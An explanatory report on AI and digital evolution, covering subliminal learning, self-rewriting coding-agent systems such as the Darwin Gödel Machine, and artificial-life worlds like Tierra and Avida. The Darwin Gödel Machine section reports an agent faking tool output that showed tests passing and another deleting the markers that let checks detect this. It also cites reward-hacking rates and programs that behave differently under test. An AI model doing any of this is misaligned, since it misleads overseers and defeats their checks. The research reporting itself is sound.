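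Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, repeated the exercise in February 2026, when the site had 2.56 million models. They could place 685,139 of them in a network of descent, including 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merged ones. Such networks depend on what developers disclose, and Bin Adil and Aamir found that developers name no parent for over 60% of models on the site.

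### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

In the procedure Nief and colleagues describe, researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune the student on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats, and then ask it to name its favourite animal. Students sometimes say "cat" far more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud's experiments the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of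 those that remained. The trait passed only if teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly to begin with.

Cloud's team gave a mathematical reason for this condition. They proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any data, cannot move it away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was trained on. Roughly, giving the teacher a love of cats slightly shifts many of its weights, and those shifts also affect which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can match the numbers by making similar shifts, which also give it the love of cats. In a student with different starting weights, the shifts that reproduce the numbers may not have that effect.

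Follow-up studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of adapters. In their tests with one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, students named wolves 50.4% of the time at the best adapter rank, up from 8.9%. Without the model's standard opening instruction, the same students named wolves only 12.9% of the time. The effect weakened when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

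Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer without adapters in a small model called Pythia-160M. They also found that the teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base. When Pythia teachers and students were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any untreated student had. When their starting weights, sizes or designs differed, 14% to 19% of students did, and the typical increase among those students was roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35 when the models were the same.

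A shared base gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But those probabilities contain far more information than text does, including the probability the teacher assigns to each animal's name. When one model trains on text that another writes, Cloud's condition of a shared base still holds as a rule of thumb, though not as a strict requirement.

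A trait must last for more than one generation to matter for evolution. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to favour owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on numbers it generated. That copy's numbers trained the next fresh copy, and the process continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation of students did so 56% of the time and the tenth 21%, while the untouched base model never did in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth of its previous value each generation. These figures probably overstate how well the trait lasts, because two of the three lineages came from teachers that the researchers picked for producing plenty of usable numbers.

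The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. A developer who tested only the models' answers could wrongly conclude that the trait was gone.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that passing on one preference, such as a favourite colour, also shifts clusters of others. Such traits may be detectable from a model's weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduced a method that used the weights to identify the hidden trait in nearly every student they trained. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that keeping students close to the base model early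 in training greatly reduced the transfer.

None of these experiments included selection. A liking for owls doesn't make a model's text more popular with developers. But if developers prefer one model's text because it is clear and accurate, that model's other traits could spread with it.

### Why AI might evolve faster than organisms

In HUN-REN's announcement of the PNAS paper, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". The argument for expecting such speed is that AI systems can inherit learned improvements, that their variation can be directed, and that they can acquire traits from systems other than their parents (horizontal transfer).

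Lamarckian inheritance lets learning add up from one generation to the next. In *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*, for example, a robot's offspring can start with the controller its parent had after learning. Suppose each of the firm's agents learns two useful lessons a week and the firm copies its agents every week. Agents in the tenth generation start with 18 lessons if copies inherit their parents' notes, and with none if they don't.

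Directed variation reduces the number of failed attempts. The model that edited the *Pokémon* scaffolds, for example, looked for a failure first and then tried to fix it. If one in 1,000 random edits helps and one in 10 planned edits does, planning cuts the average number of trials needed per helpful edit a hundredfold.

Horizontal transfer saves a lineage from having to discover everything itself. If one agent has learned to test its code and an unrelated one has learned to read error logs, either can copy the other's skill. An animal species would usually have to evolve both abilities in the same line of descent. According to the technology site Stuff, Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that provides it.

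All three advantages speed up the production of variants more than their testing. Copying a *Pokémon* scaffold takes seconds, but testing one took a 24-hour run and, with the strongest model, over $100. Selection for a trait that matters only over months, such as the ability to keep customers, would be slower still. Inherited lessons also become a burden when circumstances change. AI systems could still evolve much faster than animals, whose generations take months or years.

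### Mixing and redesign

The same flexibility could weaken cumulative selection, in which useful changes build on one another over many generations, because averaging weights dilutes those changes. If a lineage has raised a weight by a useful 0.4 and someone merges it with a model that lacks the change, an increase of 0.2 remains, and after two more such merges, 0.05. Selection would have to favour the change strongly enough to offset this halving at every merge.

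Boudry and Friederich's objection to horizontal transfer is therefore stronger for merged weights than for skills, which agents copy as whole programs. Merging is also uncommon so far, and produced only about 2% of the models in the network that Wei and colleagues built.

Their data point to a bigger obstacle on Hugging Face, where many variants branch off from a few popular base models but few go on to accumulate changes. Only 29,286 models, about 4% of the network, had both a recorded parent and recorded offspring. Even after one of these intermediate models appeared, most developers kept building from its parent. Missing records probably make the lineages look shorter than they are, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

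Training a new model from scratch breaks the chain more abruptly. Adapters for the old model generally stop being useful, because they were corrections to numbers the new model doesn't have. Wei and colleagues note that Hugging Face may record no link between successive versions such as Qwen2 and Qwen3. Yet a family tree in *LLM DNA* (2025), based on how models function and built without release dates, generally recovered the order of versions within a family, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. This fits Hendrycks's view that reused designs and data are a form of retention.

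Carriers outside the weights can survive a redesign more directly. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes keeping a record of a scaffold's past problems, the changes agents tried and the results, so that improvement can continue after a new model replaces the old one. If the firm switches models, it may have to throw away an adapter that took weeks to train, but it can copy the line telling its agents to test their code into the new model's prompt the same day.

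## What happens when people set the test for AI that rewrites itself?

In the *Pokémon* experiments, agents edited their own scaffolds, but researchers decided which scaffold to pass on. Since 2025, several research groups have automated the whole cycle of rewriting, testing and copying, and let it run for days or weeks. These systems are breeder scenarios because people still write the test. They also provide the most direct evidence so far of how selection affects AI agents.

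### Evolving a program for a task

Two earlier systems evolved something simpler than an agent. AutoML-Zero (Google, 2020) evolved learning algorithms. It started from empty programs, changed them at random and copied those that learned best on small image-recognition tasks. It produced a small neural network that learned by gradient descent, although nobody had written that method into the programs. Promptbreeder (Google DeepMind, 2023) used a language model to make the changes. It evolved both the prompts for a task and the instructions the model followed to alter them.

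Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves computer code. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the process repeats with the best programs. One evolved program sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by about 1%.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes ERA, a similar system for scientific programs. In a test on past data, ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the official forecast, which combines many teams' models. The researchers also had ERA combine pairs of methods for analysing gene activity in single cells, a process that resembles crossover, and 24 of the 55 combinations beat both of the methods they came from.

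But a better forecasting program is no better at writing programs. In ERA, the language model that does the rewriting stays the same throughout. A coding agent is different because its own scaffold is code, so an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software may also get better at rewriting itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system (DGM for short) starts with an archive that holds a single coding agent. In the main experiment, this was a small scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a command line and a crude editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. Each cycle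 has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes its offspring.
4. The offspring attempts tasks from a benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

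The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to its weight,

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no offspring yet gets about 0.12. If the archive held just those two, the program would pick the weaker one 54% of the time. An agent never leaves the archive, so the selection lies in how often each one reproduces.

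Testing costs far more than rewriting, so the program tests in stages. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. Only the strongest of these attempt another 140.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. An open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark, most of which played no part in selection, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This smaller gain is the better estimate, because choosing the top scorer from dozens of agents favors lucky scores.

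The changes were ordinary engineering. The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents but had descendants that beat every earlier agent.

### Selection and self-rewriting

The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures are for the smaller set of tasks.

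| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any rewriting | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive; each working offspring replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In the version without an archive, each offspring replaces its parent regardless of its score, as long as it can still edit code. This version has variation and heredity but almost no selection, and it hardly improved. Planned edits by a capable language model were therefore not enough, and most of the progress came from keeping track of which edits had worked.

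Most of the DGM's gain didn't depend on self-rewriting. When the original agent did all the editing, the score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. The remaining 11 points may have come from agents getting better at editing, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the fixed-editor version cost about $10,000 to run and the full DGM cost more than twice that.

The advantage of picking weaker parents is also uncertain. The gap of 8 to 10 points over always picking the top scorer probably isn't luck, because three full runs on Polyglot varied by only about 2 points. But the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a different system that always built on its best agent, went from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). It used a different sample of 50 SWE-bench tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a system that always builds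 on its best agent doesn't have to stall at 40%.

Some of the evolved scaffolds also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best SWE-bench scaffold, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The best Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is better evidence that a scaffold can adapt to one model's weaknesses.

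### Passing the test without doing the task

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had not used. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it helped develop, describes a fake log showing that a set of software tests had all passed. The log became part of the text the model was working from, so the model continued as if its code had passed.

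The researchers tried to select against this fault. They ran hidden checks on the agents' logs and scored each agent from 0 to 2 for avoiding fake tool use. The checks relied on special markers that the scaffold inserted whenever the model really used a tool. A marker in the model's ordinary text meant that the model was imitating a tool call.

One lineage reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as detecting and deleting invented output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two rewrites because an agent had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. Without markers in the log, the checks could not detect the fake tool use, which continued.

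This doesn't require an intention to deceive. The scoring rule gave the same score to an honest agent and to one whose log the checks couldn't read, and the second was easier to produce. Zhang and colleagues also found that such cases were more common when agents could see the checking code. They caught this one because the archive records every change, but that record might not help if there were thousands of changes and nobody had time to read them.

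In the main experiments, the model that suggested improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, so it could in principle have passed on answers in its suggestions. The researchers inspected the logs and code and found no sign of this.

Later work shows the problem is common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of attempts by agents to speed up or improve code and compared the score the agents could see with results on hidden tasks. The visible score rose without a real improvement in 73.8% of cases on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

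Hiding the score that decides selection seems to reduce cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent optimises a visible score, but a hidden one determines whether the system keeps a rewrite. On a separate set of tasks, the cheating rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for a human-engineered agent. The researchers had not selected for honesty. Perhaps rewrites that encouraged cheating did badly on the hidden score, though a single run can't establish that.

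### Successors in 2026

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, began with a simple scaffold around a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Before any evolution, it solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, a higher share than the DGM's best agent solved after two weeks and 80 cycles of rewriting. Better language models had raised the score more than the rewriting had.

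Their system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which changed how parents are chosen. An agent's own score is a weak predictor of how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore adds up the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, and favours agents whose lineages do well. Cattle breeders do something similar when they judge a bull by his daughters' milk yield.

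The Mendel version changed how agents make their edits. In the DGM, each edit responds to one failed task. In the Mendel version, an agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks to find a recurring fault, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task and adapt what worked. The latter is a form of horizontal transfer. With the same starting agent, 24 rewrites and 200 test attempts each, the two systems reached these scores:

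| Benchmark | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, using the Polyglot scaffold | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

On SWE-bench, the two systems differ by three tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. The Polyglot result is stronger. The Mendel version, which does not learn from other lineages, reached only 74.6% there, which supports the view that horizontal transfer speeds up AI evolution. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which neither system had evolved, the Huxley scaffold did slightly worse than the starting one, so selection for one test does not guarantee progress on another.

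Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed a different limit in *Hyperagents*. In the DGM, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and they designed it for coding. Hyperagents can rewrite that step too. When the task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, the best hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71%, while the original DGM scored zero. The starting agent also scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of this gain was trivial.

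The evolved methods for improving agents also worked in a new subject. The team took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot control, froze the part that plans changes, and had it improve agents that grade mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the best agents scored 0.63, while those produced by an unevolved planner had a median score of zero. The evolved planners had picked up generally useful habits, such as recording which changes had helped. But when the planners could keep evolving for 200 rounds, runs that started fresh reached 0.61 and runs that built on the earlier evolution reached 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier evolution helped at first, but there was no clear sign that it raised the score agents could eventually reach.

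AIDE², built by Srikanth and colleagues, breeds agents that do AI research, such as training models and devising algorithms. One agent proposed 99 rewrites of another over eight days, and the system accepted seven. The score on the hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used for selection.

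### What changes and what stays fixed

In all of these systems, people decide in advance which parts can evolve.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Learning algorithms | Tasks, permitted operations, selection rule |
| Promptbreeder | Prompts and the instructions for altering them | Language model, test questions, selection rule |
| AlphaEvolve and ERA | Programs for a given task | Language models, scoring, search method |
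| Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines | The agent's scaffold | Language models, benchmarks, rules for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including the part that plans changes | Language model, benchmarks, rule for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | The scaffold of the agent under test | Language models, the rewriting agent, tasks, budget, rule for accepting rewrites |

The agents' language models stay the same mainly because retraining them would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own model, but every offspring would then need a training run before anyone could test it. The fixed model limits what a scaffold can achieve. A better editing tool prevents clumsy mistakes, but it doesn't help much with a bug the model can't diagnose.

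Researchers fix the benchmark and the selection rule partly for safety. *Hyperagents* reports that agents can't alter the outer process that decides which of them reproduce, and that this makes experiments safer and more stable. The paper also gives preliminary results from letting agents change the rule for choosing parents. Another project, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves the evaluators along with the agents. If the test itself evolves, people lose the fixed standard they could use to tell whether the agents are still getting better at what people want.

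### Is it breeding?

Müller and colleagues see the DGM as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. They stress that the DGM's exploration is open-ended and that it improves its own ability to code as well as its benchmark scores. Boudry quotes them and replies that people chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that scores on them largely determine which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment.

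Boudry is right about the control of reproduction. An agent in the DGM can get more offspring only by scoring better, and the formula makes agents that already have many less likely to be chosen again, as a careful breeder avoids using one bull for the whole herd. An agent can't edit the formula, get more computing time or leave the sandbox. "Open-ended" also overstates a run with a fixed number of cycles and two benchmarks.

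However, the DGM does select for the ability to make working variants of oneself, which matters in any ecosystem. It discards offspring that can't edit code and so couldn't produce offspring of their own. Only 51.3% of new agents passed this requirement on SWE-bench. In nature nobody has to impose it, because sterile organisms leave no descendants. The DGM's breeders want agents that can reproduce only as a means to better coding.

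This weakens Boudry's comparison with chess computers, which have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. Getting better at chess doesn't make a program better at modifying chess programs, but a stronger coding agent may well be better at modifying agents. The agent would keep that skill if someone ran it outside the sandbox, though the skill would not give it a reason to leave, or the money and access to copy itself elsewhere.

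So the DGM is a form of breeding. It is more like an ecosystem than ordinary breeding is, because agents now write changes that engineers used to write, but people still control the copying. That control has a limit. The people running the DGM determined exactly what earned a high score and still got an agent that removed the markers, which they hadn't wanted.

### How far the loops go

Progress mostly slows down, though it should speed up if each improvement made the next one easier. AIDE² found its first two accepted rewrites within six proposals, while the other five took 79 more. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues also tested an evolved agent as the rewriter. It kept producing improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the engineers' agent. That comparison matters most for accelerating progress,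 but repeating it enough times to get a clear answer would have been very expensive.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, measured gains on tasks that were not used for selection. Their best method raised scores by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model and benchmark. On the easier benchmark, the agent that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced after the full search scored 86.6%. The best of 96 early edits scored 85.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. The full search helped more on Polyglot, where it scored 65.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best early edit.

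Self-improvement has been even harder in robotics. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports a 123-round run in which a coding agent developed skills for a simulated robot in a kitchen. The agent found some useful skills but never completed a household task. This was one run with no comparison group, so it can't show whether more computing power or a different agent would have succeeded.

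*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews research on self-improving AI and also finds that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Language models are often poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, and revising an answer can make it worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed external standard. It identifies the evaluator as the common bottleneck, because self-improvement works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

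Some levelling off is simply a property of the scale. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if quality runs from 0 to 1 and each round raises it on average by at least *η*<sub>*t*</sub>, then

*η*<sub>1</sub> + *η*<sub>2</sub> + *η*<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ 1 − *V*<sub>0</sub>

where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the starting quality. An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8 in total, however many rounds it runs, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This is little more than the observation that nobody can score over 100%, and it puts no limit on abilities that the test doesn't measure. The Mendel scaffold reached 96.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Further selection on Polyglot would have almost nothing left to work with, even if the agent could still improve a great deal. Someone would first have to write a harder test.

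AI companies improve their systems on a much larger scale than these experiments, with people and models working together. Chen and colleagues discuss an essay in which Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software. According to the essay, the remaining bottleneck is choosing which research problems matter. This is hard partly because nobody can easily check whether a research direction is good. It also requires deciding what deserves a test, and a better evaluator doesn't help with that.

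## What happens when digital programs compete only to survive?

In every system in the last section, test scores determined which variants got copied. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, have built worlds that work without a test. These worlds come closer to the ecosystem scenario than any breeding programme does.

### Tierra

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built at the University of Delaware. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single program in the soup, the "ancestor", which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself.

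To copy itself, the ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. The copy starts to run as a separate program, and the parent begins making another copy. Making each copy takes a little over 800 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill most of the soup.

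The programs take turns using the processor. Once the soup is 80% full, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors move towards the front of its queue. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error. Other mutations occur at random throughout the soup.

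Ray gave the programs no task, but his rules still affected which ones succeeded. If every turn is equally long, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. Ray could cancel this advantage by giving longer programs proportionally longer turns.

### Parasites, hosts and cheats

Programs in Tierra can't overwrite each other's memory, but they can read and run each other's code. They find code by searching for short markers instead of exact addresses. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. A one-bit mutation can turn the first marker into the second. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring has no copying routine.

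The offspring can't reproduce alone. But if a complete program is nearby, the offspring's search for the missing marker leads to that program's copying routine, which copies whatever block of memory the calling program specifies. The short program can therefore reproduce as a parasite. It has 44% less to copy than its host and competes with it for space, but doesn't damage it directly. When parasites crowd out the hosts, most parasites no longer have a copying routine within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes them sooner and the hosts recover.

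Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Ray found a series of further types:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Runs a neighbour's code, even among resistant hosts |
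| Hyperparasite | 80 | Runs its own code and takes over parasites' processor time |
| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program next to it |
| Cheat | 27 | Takes control from neighbouring social programs |

The new parasite descended from the old one in a single step, when seven instructions replaced one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade a population of resistant hosts.

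The hyperparasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying code, the code keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyperparasite.

This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Social programs then took over. Each must pass control through the end of a similar neighbour to get back to its own beginning, so it can be shorter but depends on that neighbour. Cheats sit between two social programs and capture control as it passes. *Messenger*, the University of Delaware's magazine, reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

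Parasites also helped other programs coexist. Ray turned mutation off and started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

Selection did not always keep a population alive. In two long runs, the average program became about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Longer programs pick up more errors per copy, and eventually so few offspring could reproduce that both populations died out.

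### Avida

Programs in Tierra mainly evolved new ways of getting copied. Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, lets researchers study other abilities too. Each Avida program has its own protected memory, so it can't run a neighbour's copying routine. A program gets extra processor time if it performs logic tasks on numbers it reads in, and this lets it copy itself faster.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. They started each population with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but couldn't do any of nine logic tasks. Doing the easiest task doubled a program's processor time, and doing the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

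After nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more variants on average. The simpler tasks were necessary because they preserved pieces of code that EQU could reuse, but no particular task was essential. When one or two of the simpler tasks went unrewarded, 34% of populations still evolved EQU.

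In the population the researchers traced most closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled a simpler task and cut fitness by more than half, so the lineage would have looked like a failure at that point. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

Avida's reward table makes these experiments partly a form of breeding. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) removed the extra rewards for harder tasks and added parasites. A host had to perform at least one task to obtain resources, but a parasite that could perform the same task could infect the host and take 80% of its processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

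A host can escape its parasites by switching to another task. Many parasites could perform four or five tasks, including some that hosts had already abandoned, so switching back and forth between two easy tasks was not enough. Hosts had to keep finding new tasks, and the remaining ones tended to be harder. In a further experiment, the researchers let hosts evolve against parasites that could no longer change. Those hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved with them.

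This is good evidence that competition can build up an ability that nobody rewards directly. But the researchers had made logic tasks the only way to escape infection. With a different rule, the hosts would presumably have evolved something else.

### Different behaviour under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In one, Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida, wanted to study other effects of evolution without letting programs reproduce any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent.

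Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble normal ones, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Some programs only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up, so they had a chance of passing the test and running fast afterwards. He succeeded by tracking reproduction in the real population and comparing each program with its ancestors.

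Ofria's filter removed every fast mutant that ran fast during the test and left those that ran slowly during it. This didn't require the programs to be aware of the test. The same could happen with any safety test that determines which variants survive, if some variants behave differently during the test and the difference is heritable. Varying the test makes this harder, but Ofria's experience suggests that monitoring after release is also necessary.

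### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and Avida also starts with a handwritten program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying programs could arise without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, some of which could copy a byte from one place to another.

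In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split it in two again. While running, a program could overwrite its own code and its partner's. The researchers set no goal and never added or removed a program, so a program could spread only by replacing others' bytes with its own.

It is hard to recognise a self-copying program by reading random code, so the researchers looked for signs that one had taken over. They calculated

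*H* − *C*/*n*

where *H* measures how varied the individual bytes are, *C* is the size of the soup in bits after compression, and *n* is the number of bytes. In random data, *H* is 8 bits per byte and compression saves nothing, so the result is about zero. If copies of one program fill the soup, the bytes might still have a variety of 4 bits, but the repetition lets the soup shrink to perhaps half a bit per byte. The result is then 3.5.

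The researchers also gave every byte an invisible label that moved with it when a program copied it. The soup began with about 8 million different labels. Without a takeover, the number settled at around 3 million, and during a takeover it collapsed. In one run, they used the labels to trace the first self-copying program to around epoch 2,355.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. When the researchers planted a handwritten self-copying program, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Without one, only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover that early, so few of the self-copying programs could have been there from the start. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations as with them, so the researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

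A later study by members of the same Google team weakens that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a direct test for self-copying. The test pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, and repeats this with the offspring for five generations to see whether most of the code survives. On average, the interacting soup produced its first self-copying program after about 5 million tested programs. Generating programs at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when half of the random bytes were instructions.

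Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copying program. But such a program needs interaction to spread, because it has to meet other programs to overwrite them. The 2024 study had measured only takeovers, which require a self-copying program both to arise and to spread.

The programming language also matters a great deal. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copying programs took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly all runs. None arose in SUBLEQ, where the shortest one the researchers could write had 60 bytes, or in a variant that needed only 25. A particular sequence of 25 bytes occurs by chance about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts, although other sequences might also work.

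An AI agent is far longer than 25 bytes, so it could not arise this way, but it doesn't have to, because people have already built it. These experiments are more relevant to the origin of life than to the risks of AI.

### Language models in Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. The last one running wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors. A warrior's fitness depended on how long it survived and how few opponents survived with it. The warriors competed to survive, but the researchers' program chose which ones to keep and modify.

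At first, the researchers evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 rounds of modification for each opponent. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior could do so against only 28% on average, because it had adapted to one opponent.

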